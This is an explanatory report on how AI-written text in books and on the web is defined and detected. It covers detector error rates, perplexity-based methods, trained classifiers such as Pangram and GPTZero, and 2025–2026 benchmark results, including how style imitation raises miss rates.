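# AI-Written Text in Books and on the Web: How Well It Can Be Detected and What It Does to Readers' Trust

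## What counts as AI-written text, and how detection errors are measured

AI-written text is prose whose wording comes wholly or partly from a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of existing writing to predict the next word. Researchers had such programs for several years, but wide use began after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which writes essays, product reviews or chapters of novels on request. AI-written text has since spread through websites, newspapers, scientific papers and books, mostly without a label, and companies and universities have built programs to detect it. Readers of a book from 2026 usually cannot tell from the page or the shop's listing whether a person or a model wrote it.

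Amazon, the largest outlet for self-published books, requires authors to declare AI-generated text when they upload a book (*Content Guidelines*), but buyers do not see the declaration. Amazon introduced the rule for Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), its self-publishing service, in September 2023 (Publishers Weekly, *Amazon Issues New AI Guidelines for Its KDP Platform*). A writers' association had asked for a label on every listing, but Amazon had not agreed to one, according to the Authors Guild's *Amazon's New Disclosure Policy for AI-Generated Book Content*. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon since 2023 for *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, and none of the novels disclosed whether it contained AI text.

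Reading closely is often not enough to identify AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants, who recognised AI-written self-descriptions 50 to 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. People who write with language models every day do much better.

Even when a book has a traditional publisher, it may remain unclear whether AI wrote it. *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that in March 2026 Hachette cancelled the US release of the horror novel *Shy Girl* and took it off British shelves after accusations that its author, Mia Ballard, had used AI, which Ballard denied. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an independent analysis that found the book largely AI-generated. According to the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026), Hachette spoke of a long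 and thorough review but made no definitive statement, and in April there was still no consensus about how the book was written.

### How a language model writes

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After "She closed the door and", a model might give "walked" a probability of 12%, "locked" 9%, "leaned" 7%, and thousands of other tokens much smaller probabilities (the numbers are invented). Always picking the most likely token produces repetitive prose, while picking at random from the whole vocabulary produces bad words too often. The usual rules therefore pick at random from only the more likely tokens, as the survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko, 2024) explains.

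A base model is trained only to continue text. It can continue a story from its opening lines, but if asked to write a story, it may continue the request instead. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind ChatGPT, by training it further on instructions and on people's ratings of its answers. The tuned model responds to "write a fantasy story in a lighthearted tone" with the story. It still writes one token at a time, but the extra training changes which tokens are likely, and this changes the style of its text.

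### From spell-checking to a whole book

About two-thirds of the writing requests in an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations asked the program to change text that the user had supplied. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) takes this finding as its starting point. The model's contribution to a text can vary widely. In the lightest cases, a person writes an essay and the model corrects the spelling and grammar. In heavier edits, the model rephrases sentences for fluency, changes the tone, shortens the piece or translates it. The model contributes more when it writes all the prose from a person's outline or headline, and most when someone types "write a story" and it decides the plot as well as the words.

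AI-edited text is text that a person drafted and a language model then corrected, rephrased or translated. AI-generated text is text whose wording a language model produced, even if a person later edited it. Text is hard to classify when a person wrote a full draft and a model replaced nearly every sentence.

Thai and colleagues explain why text produced by both a person and a model is hard to classify. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, each word has one author, and the only difficulty is finding where the author changes. If a model paraphrases the person's paragraph, the ideas are the person's and the words are the model's, so there is no such boundary to find. They therefore trained their detector, EditLens, to estimate how much a model has changed a text instead of who wrote each word. In their examples, edits made with the instruction "Fix any mistakes" score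 low, while "Make it more descriptive" scores higher because it keeps the writer's ideas but rewrites much of the language.

Two texts can have the same degree of AI editing even though a model edited them differently, because the degree depends on both how much of the text it changed and how heavily. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines the overall magnitude of AI editing as S = Q × M, where Q is the proportion of words affected and M is the average size of the change to those words, from 0 to 1. If a model swaps 800 words of a 1,000-word essay for near-synonyms, with an average change of 0.25, then S = 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If it leaves 800 words of another essay alone and inserts 200 new ones, each counting as a change of 1, then S = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 again, though a teacher might accept the first essay and object to the second.

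Rules and studies differ on what counts as AI-written text. Amazon counts a book as AI-generated if a tool created the actual text, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards", and it treats machine translations the same way. If the author wrote the text and used a tool to refine it, Amazon calls the result AI-assisted and doesn't require a declaration. Chakrabarty and colleagues classify novels by the finished text alone. They put a novel in the "substantial" class when a detector attributes more than 25% of it to AI, and in the "light" class when the share is smaller but above zero. The two schemes can therefore classify the same novel differently. If a person drafted a novel and a model rephrased it throughout, Amazon's wording requires no declaration, but the novel might well be classed as "substantial". If a model drafted the novel and a person rewrote it line by line, Amazon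 requires a declaration, but the detector might find no AI text.

*Your AI Text is not Mine* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) lists five definitions of AI-written text that researchers already use and adds two more. For example, a model might have produced 30% of the tokens in an essay. A rule for whole documents flags the essay if the limit is 25% but not if the limit is 50%. A sentence-by-sentence rule marks the model's sentences and leaves the teacher to judge the essay. A rule about intent marks only the sentences that came from forbidden requests to the model, so it may mark none. Another definition applies regardless of who wrote the text and flags wording that does not occur in a reference collection of human writing, on the reasoning that a model can reproduce human phrases.

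The definition of AI-written text determines what a detector learns. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), a mathematical biologist's essay on the logic of detection, puts this formally. Every text has a production history, Z, which nobody can see in the finished text. Whoever builds a training collection applies a rule g that reduces each history to a label, Y = g(Z), either "human" or "AI". The detector then estimates Y from the text alone. Even if its estimates are highly accurate, the detector can be useless to a school whose own rule differs from g.

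### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector is a program that reads a text and returns a score, usually higher the more the text resembles a model's work. A score of 98% could mean a 98% probability that a model wrote the text, but according to Schnell it could also be the share of sentences that look AI-like, a ranking against a reference collection, or a raw output rescaled to look like a percentage.

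To get from a score to a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as AI. Two errors are then possible, and Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, an economists' comparison of commercial detectors, define them in the standard way. With s for the score and τ for the threshold:

- The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags as AI: FPR(τ) = Pr[s ≥ τ | human].
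- The false-negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it fails to flag: FNR(τ) = Pr[s < τ | AI].

Raising the threshold cuts false positives and adds false negatives. Take an invented detector and 1,000 texts, 500 by people and 500 by models:

| Threshold | Human texts flagged (of 500) | False-positive rate | AI texts missed (of 500) | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60 | 12% | 5 | 1% |
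| 0.50 | 20 | 4% | 25 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1% | 75 | 15% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0% | 200 | 40% |

Which row is best depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A website clearing out fake reviews might accept the top row, since a wrongly deleted review does little harm. A university that punishes students because of a flag should choose the bottom row, even though it misses two in five AI texts. One common method picks the threshold at which the share of AI texts caught exceeds the false-positive rate by the widest margin, which here is 0.50 (95% minus 4%). That method treats the two errors as equally bad, and they seldom are. Jabarian and Imas suggest instead choosing the highest false-positive rate the institution can tolerate, say 0.5%, setting each detector's threshold to stay within it, and then comparing how much AI text each one misses. Under that cap, the invented detector needs a threshold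 of 0.95.

The zero in the bottom row is also only an estimate. If a detector flags none of 500 human texts, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one text in 170, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials).

Because every threshold gives a different pair of errors, researchers often report a single figure that covers all thresholds. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores above a randomly chosen human one. A value of 1 means that every AI text scores above every human text, and 0.5 means that the scores are no better than guessing. The AUROC measures how well a detector ranks texts, but it is a poor guide to the error rates at a particular threshold. The invented detector has an AUROC of about 0.99, yet it flags 12% of human writers at the threshold in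 the top row and misses 40% of AI texts at the one in the bottom row. Some studies therefore report how much AI text a detector catches at a fixed, low false-positive rate.

Both error rates also depend on where the line between human and AI text is drawn. Flagging a person's essay that a model has lightly polished is a false positive if the essay counts as human, but a correct detection if it counts as AI. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) found that detectors often flag such text. Thai and colleagues tuned one version of EditLens for both boundaries. The best threshold was 0.039 for separating purely human text from anything a model had touched, and 0.960 for separating fully AI-generated text from everything else. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses two cut-offs together with a version of EditLens, classifying scores below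 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited and higher scores as AI-generated.

The base rate is the true share of AI-written texts in the collection being tested, which is 50% in the invented example. Each error rate is measured within only one group, human texts or AI texts, so a change in the base rate alone does not affect it. The base rate does affect the proportion of flags that are mistaken, which can become large when AI texts are rare.

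### Why researchers use text from before ChatGPT

Measuring a false-positive rate requires texts that people definitely wrote, and we can't be sure of that for an unlabelled webpage from 2025. Researchers mostly solve this by using older texts. Thai and colleagues took their human examples (product reviews, news stories, amateur fiction) from before models became widely available in 2022. Dibia, who studied readers' suspicions in Amazon reviews, treats any book published before ChatGPT as free of model-written text.

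Treating text from before ChatGPT's release as human-written is a sound rule of thumb, though not a perfect one. Developers could already pay to use GPT-3, one of the earlier models, so a little of that text was probably machine-written. Jabarian and Imas avoided this problem by using only passages from before 2020. A webpage with an old date can also contain newer text.

The larger problem is that old writing differs from new writing. Of the 1,992 human passages that Jabarian and Imas used, 1,000 are excerpts from pre-2000 novels held by Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. A detector that correctly labels all of these excerpts as human might do worse on a recently self-published romance, whose writer may have picked up habits from years of reading chatbot prose. Dycke and colleagues had 99 people compose texts in an editor that logged every change, every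 request to a model and every reply, which produced more than 350 recent texts with a known history. This evidence is reliable, but it is laborious to collect, and there is far less of it than a web archive can supply.

### The share of a collection and the author of one text

A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can estimate what share of a large collection is AI-written. If p is the true share, the detector flags a fraction f = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, and rearranging gives p = (f − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR). If the invented detector, at a threshold of 0.50, flags 1,310 of 10,000 novels, then p = (0.131 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.04) = 0.10, so about 1,000 of the novels are AI-written. The estimate depends on error rates that hold for novels of that kind, but it does not require the detector to be right about any particular novel.

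The formula cannot show whether a model wrote a particular novel, because it does not identify which of the 1,310 flags are mistaken. Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, warned that its August 2026 estimate of AI text on the web describes rates across large collections and cannot be used to label any single document, according to the marketing agency Relevant Audience. A publisher, court or reader who wants to know who wrote one book needs what Schnell calls authentication, meaning evidence that connects that work to a particular person.

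## How detectors recognise machine-written prose

A detector has only the finished text, so it needs a measurable difference between a model's prose and a person's. The simplest approach is to count words and punctuation marks. Researchers have also used language models to compute how predictable a text is. The leading commercial detectors of 2026 are neural networks trained on very large numbers of labelled texts.

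### Counting words and punctuation marks

Chatbots often use words such as "delve" and "testament", em dashes, lists of three, and contrasts of the form "it's not just X, it's Y". These habits are stylometric markers, measurable features of wording, punctuation and sentence structure that help identify who or what wrote a text. In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted four stylometric markers on English-language webpages published after ChatGPT's release.

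| Uses per 10,000 words | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2024 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas (before the "and" in a list) | 34.0 | 44.1 | 55.5 |
| AI vocabulary (27 words and phrases) | 11.9 | 23.6 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

All four markers became more common over the three years, but not steadily. Em dashes were rarer in late 2024 than in early 2023, even though AI text was spreading throughout. The vocabulary count peaked at 28.2 in late 2025 and then fell a little. Newer models probably write differently from older ones, in which case any list of telltale words goes out of date. The counts also include pages written by people, so some of the rise could come from people who have picked up chatbots' phrases.

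These counts can't show who wrote a particular page. A 500-word page contains 0.56 em dashes on average at the 2026 rate and 0.29 at the 2023 rate, so a page with one dash or none is unremarkable in either year. Across 1,000 such pages, the expected totals are about 560 and 290, a gap far too large to be chance because the quirks of individual writers average out over many pages. But a novelist who loves dashes may use more of them on a single page than any chatbot, and someone who tells the chatbot to avoid dashes may get a page without any. The vocabulary list has the same weakness, since it includes "key", "significant" and "essential", which were already common before 2022.

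Combining many weak markers works better than relying on one. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, computed 22 features of each text, including average sentence length, the ratio of distinct words to all words, comma density, repeated word pairs and the rate of contractions. They trained classifiers on these features, using human and AI answers to the same questions, and each classifier returned a score between 0 and 1. Chatbot answers usually run longer than people's, so a classifier could have done well just by measuring length. To prevent this, the researchers matched each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its length before training.

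A larger version with more than 60 features did as well as neural networks on the kind of text it had trained on, but none of the detectors compared held up well when both the subject matter and the model changed. The two most useful features were the density of stock AI phrases and how much the text's predictability varied from sentence to sentence, which takes a language model to measure.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

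A language model can also apply its next-token probabilities to a text that somebody else wrote. A program feeds in the text and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number. For a text s with L tokens x₁ to x_L, the log-perplexity is

log PPL(s) = −(1/L) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

and the perplexity is e raised to that value. In words, it is the average surprise per token, where an unlikely token counts as a large surprise.

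Suppose a text begins "She closed the door and" and continues "walked to the window". A model might give these four words probabilities of 0.12, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10 (all numbers here are invented). Their negative natural logarithms are 2.12, 1.20, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.58, so the perplexity is e^1.58, or about 4.9. This is roughly equivalent to choosing among five equally likely words each time. If the text continues "apologised to the hinges" instead, the probabilities might be 0.0005, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.0002, which gives a perplexity of about 96.

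Models mostly choose likely tokens, so their text tends to have lower perplexity than people's. A basic detector flags any text whose perplexity falls below a cut-off. GPTZero, one of the best-known commercial detectors, originally combined perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies along the text. Perplexity still carries some signal on its own. Baidya and colleagues used old, small models to score text from newer ones and reached an AUROC of about 0.91.

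Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, improved on this by looking at what happens to a text's probability when its wording changes slightly. Their method has three steps:

1. A small model hides random two-word stretches, about 15% of the words in all, and fills the gaps with its own suggestions. It does this 100 times, which produces 100 slightly different versions.
2. The language model under suspicion computes the log-probability of the original and of each version.
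3. The program subtracts the versions' average from the original's value: d(x) = log p(x) − average log p(x̃). If the gap is large, the program flags the text.

The reasoning is that a model's own text sits near a local peak of its probability, because the model picks likely words, so almost any change makes the text less likely. People don't choose words by that model's probabilities, so changing a few of their words can raise or lower the probability, and the average change stays close to zero. The researchers tested this on 500 news articles and on articles that models had continued from the first 30 tokens. For text from GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier method of this type.

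DetectGPT worked best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, which OpenAI did not provide for ChatGPT, and it had to score a hundred versions of every passage. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) removed most of that computation. It compares each token with the alternatives that a language model would probably have generated at that point, given the words before it. This requires no rewritten versions, so the model processes the passage only once.

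A harder problem is that detectors don't have access to the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The reply was unsurprising given the prompt, but without it, "capybara" and "astrophysics" in one paragraph look very surprising. The reply's perplexity was well above the average for human text, so a simple perplexity test would have classified it as human, as DetectGPT did.

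Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for odd subject matter by using two closely related models. It divides the text's log-perplexity by a second quantity, the log of the cross-perplexity:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

To compute the cross-perplexity, the program takes one model's next-token probabilities at each position and calculates how surprising a token drawn from them would be, on average, under the other model. This is roughly the surprise to expect if a model had written the text. A strange subject raises both perplexity and cross-perplexity, so their ratio stays low for machine text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.901, and Binoculars correctly flagged it. Although the two models were versions of Falcon-7B, an open model unrelated to ChatGPT, the method caught over 90% of ChatGPT samples at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. In 2025, *AdaDetectGPT* added a function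 learned from training data to this kind of score, which brings the method closer to a trained classifier.

All of these methods can mistake human text for a model's if the words are easy to predict. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, give the Declaration of Independence as an example. It appears in language models' training data, so they predict its wording very well and its perplexity is low. DetectGPT's comparison doesn't help much here, since changing a memorised sentence makes it less likely, just as changing a generated one does. Formulaic writing is also easy to predict. Every model predicts "4, 5, 6" after "1, 2, 3", and legal notices and form letters contain long stretches that are nearly as predictable. Hans and colleagues say that their score estimates whether a similar model could have generated the text, not whether one did.

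These detectors also become less reliable as the language models they use for scoring become outdated. In *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested several open-source detectors, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, on text from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and two other recent models. The detectors did very badly on scientific abstracts, peer reviews and product reviews, which the researchers attribute to the older language models inside them. Most of the researchers work for GPTZero, which sells a competing product, but their explanation is plausible because a 2023 model is a poor guide to the probabilities a 2026 model assigns to words.

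### Training a classifier on matched pairs

To train a classifier, developers give a neural network many texts labelled "human" or "AI", and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. The developers don't need to decide in advance how machine prose differs from human prose, but the network can learn the wrong difference. If the AI essays in the collection are longer than the human ones, cover other topics or open with "Sure, here is an essay", the network can score well without learning anything about prose style. OpenAI withdrew its classifier of this type in 2023 because it was not accurate enough.

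Pangram, a detector from a Brooklyn company that Emi and Spero run, seems to be the one researchers in this field use most. Chakrabarty and colleagues used it for their novels, and Pew used an open version. Emi and Spero's technical report explains how they tried to keep the detector from learning differences in topic or length instead of differences in writing. For each human text, they had a language model write a "synthetic mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length. For a three-star restaurant review, they asked for a three-star review of the same restaurant with the same number of words. For a student essay, they had the model suggest a title and then write a new essay under it. Some prompts also included the original's opening sentences, which pushes the model to imitate the writer and makes the pair harder to tell apart. Emi and Spero then removed giveaway phrases, so that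 the remaining difference was mostly in how the text was written.

They had about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, including 15 million reviews and 7 million texts from books, but using more of them at random soon stopped helping. Most examples were too easy. Beyond about 40,000 examples for each kind of writing, accuracy levelled off, and even a million examples in total did not take it above 98%. So they looked for difficult examples, a technique known as hard-negative mining:

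1. Train a first version of the detector on a modest set of human texts and their mirrors.
2. Run it over the large pool of human texts and collect the ones it wrongly flags as AI.
3. Have a language model write a mirror of each of these texts, add both to the training set and train again.
4. Repeat for as long as the detector keeps improving.

The mirrors in the third step make the detector learn what separates a human text from an AI version of it. If Emi and Spero had added only the wrongly flagged human texts, the detector could have learned that anything resembling a stiff encyclopedia entry is human. On human texts held back from training, the overall false-positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

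A classifier trained this way relies on having seen text similar to what it has to judge. In 2024 Emi and Spero found that Pangram also recognised text from several open models missing from its training data, so some of what it learns carries over to other models, within limits. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 wrote versions of 100 scientific abstracts soon after its release, Pangram 3.2 classified 66% of them as fully human. A later version did much better, presumably because it had been trained on the new model's text. When it announced version 3.3, Pangram acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human.

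Instead of training a specialised detector, one can now describe the task to a general-purpose model and ask for its judgement. Baidya and colleagues found this far weaker than trained classifiers, though the strongest model they tried was GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. By contrast, *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that frontier models wrongly flagged few human documents, and that their accuracy in judging who supplied the prose and who supplied the ideas correlated strongly with their general ability (0.94).

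### What "70% AI" means

The percentage that Pangram reports is the fraction of the text that it classified as AI-written, according to its *Inference API* documentation for programmers. A sample result in the documentation, based on ten segments of text, is 70% AI-written, 20% AI-assisted and 10% human. The 70% is easy to misread as the probability that a model wrote the document.

*Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that can read at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so it processes longer documents in pieces. The program first scores fixed-size, overlapping windows of text. Where a score is uncertain, or two neighbouring windows get different labels, it rescores the text in smaller windows to find where the change happens. Then it groups sentences with similar scores into segments and labels each one as human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted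 or AI-generated. It can't resolve passages shorter than about 75 words, so it can't pick out one AI sentence in a human paragraph. The developers also adjusted the scores so that a false positive is five times less likely than a false negative, a built-in trade-off that may not suit every school or publisher.

The label a detector gives a sentence depends partly on the surrounding text. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) found that identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed. It also tested Pangram 4.1 on a French article from 2024 that credits many of its passages to ChatGPT-4o. Pangram rated the article 93% human, and some of the ChatGPT passages were in segments it labelled human with high confidence. One document is not enough to estimate an error rate, but this result shows that a percentage for a whole document can hide passages known to be AI-written.

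Each window also gets an "AI assistance score" from 0 to 1, which isn't a probability either. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) assigns scores up to 0.25 to human writing, 0.25 to 0.5 to light assistance, 0.5 to 0.75 to moderate assistance and anything higher to AI. Pangram 4 computes the score as P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted), according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, a software company's blog post that quotes the developer's documentation. Two different situations can therefore produce the same score. If the detector gives a probability of 1 that a model edited a person's draft, the score is 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it gives fully human and fully AI text a probability of 0.5 each, the score is 0.5 + 0 = 0.5.

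To score a whole book, Chakrabarty and colleagues divided the number of windows that Pangram labelled as anything other than human-written by the total number of windows. A novel with 30 such windows out of 200 scores 15%, which puts it in their "light" class. The score would be the same whether a model had written all 30 passages from scratch or only polished them.

GPTZero and Originality.ai, the two rivals that appear most often in comparisons, present their results differently. GPTZero no longer relies on perplexity and is now a trained neural network too. Adam and colleagues designed it to return three probabilities for a document: human, AI and mixed. The mixed class separates the share of AI text from the detector's confidence, so GPTZero can report high confidence that a document is partly AI. It also scores each sentence, and its Deep Scan feature estimates which sentences most raised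 or lowered the document's score.

GPTZero also classes polished text, meaning a person's draft that a model has tidied up, as AI. Pangram 3.1 treats spelling and grammar fixes as light assistance, and counts a document with only extremely minor help as human. A student who runs an essay through a chatbot for grammar could get an AI verdict from one company and a human or lightly assisted verdict from the other, even if both detectors work as designed. Verdicts from Pangram alone have also differed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that when Pangram introduced its four labels, paying customers saw all of them, but free users saw lightly assisted text as "Human" and moderately assisted text as "AI-generated". Pangram conceded that drawing these boundaries was "more of an art than a science."

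Originality.ai specialises in marketing and web content, and it has tended to flag text as AI-written more readily. Emi and Spero found in 2024 that it wrongly flagged 9% of human texts, while GPTZero missed 10% of AI texts. Adam and colleagues also found Originality.ai's false-positive rate too high in 2026. Both papers come from competitors, and each ranks its own product first. Epoch AI, a research institute that compared Originality.ai, Pangram and GPTZero, noted that Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a "Mixed" verdict, which Originality.ai does not.

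### Estimating how heavily a model edited a text

To build EditLens, Thai and colleagues had language models edit human texts, with changes ranging from light corrections to complete rewrites. They measured how much each edited version differed from the original. One measure was cosine distance, for which a program turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning, then compares the directions of the two lists. The distance is near 0 if the model barely changed the text and grows with the extent of the changes. The researchers checked that these distances agreed with the judgement of people trained to spot AI style.

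EditLens is a language model trained to predict how far an edited text is from its original, using only the edited version. This makes it usable for teachers and publishers, who rarely have the untouched draft. However, its score is an estimate of how much texts that read like this one have usually changed, not a measurement of how much this particular text has changed. A person whose natural style resembles a chatbot's edits can therefore get a score above zero without having used one.

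Simple marker counts would be poor at detecting AI editing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* examined 14 stylometric features and found that they identify AI-written text much more reliably than AI-edited text. But its analysis of word choice found traces of editing. "Notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, "consequently" 21 times as often and "additionally" six times. None of the 14 features captures such words, but EditLens can detect them because it processes the text itself.

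Some evidence suggests that the resulting scores track real editing. Bao and colleagues combine MixDetect's scores for single words into an overall measure of editing, which ranked texts in nearly the same order as EditLens (rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 in two tests). The measure rose when a model edited a text further, fell when people edited AI text, and hardly changed when people edited other people's writing. The last result is the most reassuring, because a useful measure of AI editing shouldn't change much when no AI is involved.

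Pangram adopted the EditLens approach for its version 3 detectors and released two small versions, together called Open Pangram, for non-commercial use. Pangram says they run on a laptop. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used the model described in Pangram's *Model Card for editlens_Llama-3.2-3B*, an open base model that the company trained further on this task. The analysts counted a page as showing signs of AI if it scored 0.2 or more, a cut-off they chose to match the results of the commercial Pangram 3.3.

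The two detectors agreed on 96% of the 62,370 pages that Pew ran through both. Because most webpages are human-written, two detectors that flagged pages at random, each at its usual rate, would already agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So the detectors gave similar totals for the web but disagreed about a fair number of the pages that at least one of them flagged.

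### Why models leave a trace

Bestvater and colleagues trace the markers to training data in which some kinds of writing, such as journalism and academic prose, are overrepresented. That can't be the whole explanation, because base models learn from the same sort of data and their text mostly goes undetected. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram rated text from base Llama-3-8B as 97% and 99% likely to be human on average, compared with 30% and 17% for the instruction-tuned version. This suggests that these detectors mainly pick up the effects of instruction tuning.

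## How often detectors are wrong, and on which texts

In tests by researchers outside the detector companies, the leading commercial detectors make very few mistakes on text that a chatbot wrote on request and nobody edited. Their error rates climb when a model imitates a particular author, polishes a person's draft or rewrites text to disguise it. This is the pattern we would expect if detectors mainly pick up the habits that instruction tuning gives a model.

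### Text straight from a chatbot

Besides the old novels, the 1,992 human passages that Jabarian and Imas collected include 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, keeping its substance and structure but not its wording. The two economists ran everything through Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, that had learned from the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. These are the errors at a threshold of 0.5:

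| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed (lowest and highest of the four models) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

The RoBERTa classifier misses so little AI text only because it flags nearly everything.

Originality.ai's worst result was missing 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages, more because of the threshold than because it couldn't tell the texts apart. Its AUROC never fell below 0.98, but it scored much of Opus's fiction so low that the threshold that best separated the novels was 0.0032 on a scale from 0 to 1. A customer would not know that a score of 0.3 is high for a novel. When Jabarian and Imas fitted a separate threshold to each genre, Originality.ai missed less than 5% in every category. Those fitted thresholds make all the detectors look more accurate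 than they are, because the economists chose them on the same passages they used to measure the errors.

Jabarian and Imas also compared the detectors under a "policy cap" on false positives, the method they recommend. Only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5% without missing much more AI text. GPTZero and Originality.ai could do so at a cap of 1%. Even at a cap of 0.01%, Pangram missed only about 1% of the text from most models, but 1,992 human passages are too few to confirm a false positive rate that low, since a single mistaken flag amounts to 0.05%.

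Half of the human passages were also unusually easy to tell from AI text. Some of the excerpts from old novels contain no full stops, which raised the average reading level of the human fiction to an implausible grade 45, compared with grades 8 to 10 for the AI versions. A detector could tell those excerpts from their AI versions by punctuation alone.

Epoch AI's June 2026 test used more recent writing. Its 495 human passages, each about 500 words long, came from 99 established bloggers, short-story writers and scientists, and all were written before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 99 passages from prompts of a few words, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and another 99 imitating the human authors.

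| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| AI with a simple prompt, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| AI imitating an author, missed | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |
| Imitations of fiction, missed | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
| Imitations of blogs, missed | 4 of 99 | 6 of 99 | 19 of 99 |
| Imitations of scientific prose, missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

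Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction. It wrongly flagged about one in ten of the passages by published short-story writers, but it had flagged almost none of the passages from the old novels in the 2025 test. The difference may be due to the newer prose or to a newer version of the product.

Zero flags among 495 passages is a weak guarantee of a low false positive rate, especially since five passages by one author are not five independent tests. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) provides better evidence. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had published between 2009 and 2018, which puts the true rate for this kind of text at no more than about 0.11%. In a smaller check, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram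 and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts.

### Imitated styles and new models

To produce the imitations, Epoch AI showed each model five real passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, on a subject of the model's choosing. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero missed 11%, and the third detector missed 18%. Epoch AI counted "Mixed" verdicts as misses, because no person had written any part of these texts. Counting them as catches would lower Pangram's miss rate to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%.

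Genre made more difference than the choice of detector. All three detectors missed roughly a quarter or more of the imitated scientific prose, but only 1 to 5% of the imitated fiction. Pangram did worst on Gemini's imitations of scientists, missing 16 of 33. This may be because scientists share much of their phrasing, so a model that has picked up the register has few chances to fall back on its own habits, whereas a story requires many free choices about image, dialogue and rhythm. The fiction results are fairly good news for readers of novels, although the models had only five samples to work from and Epoch AI tried no heavier kind of imitation.

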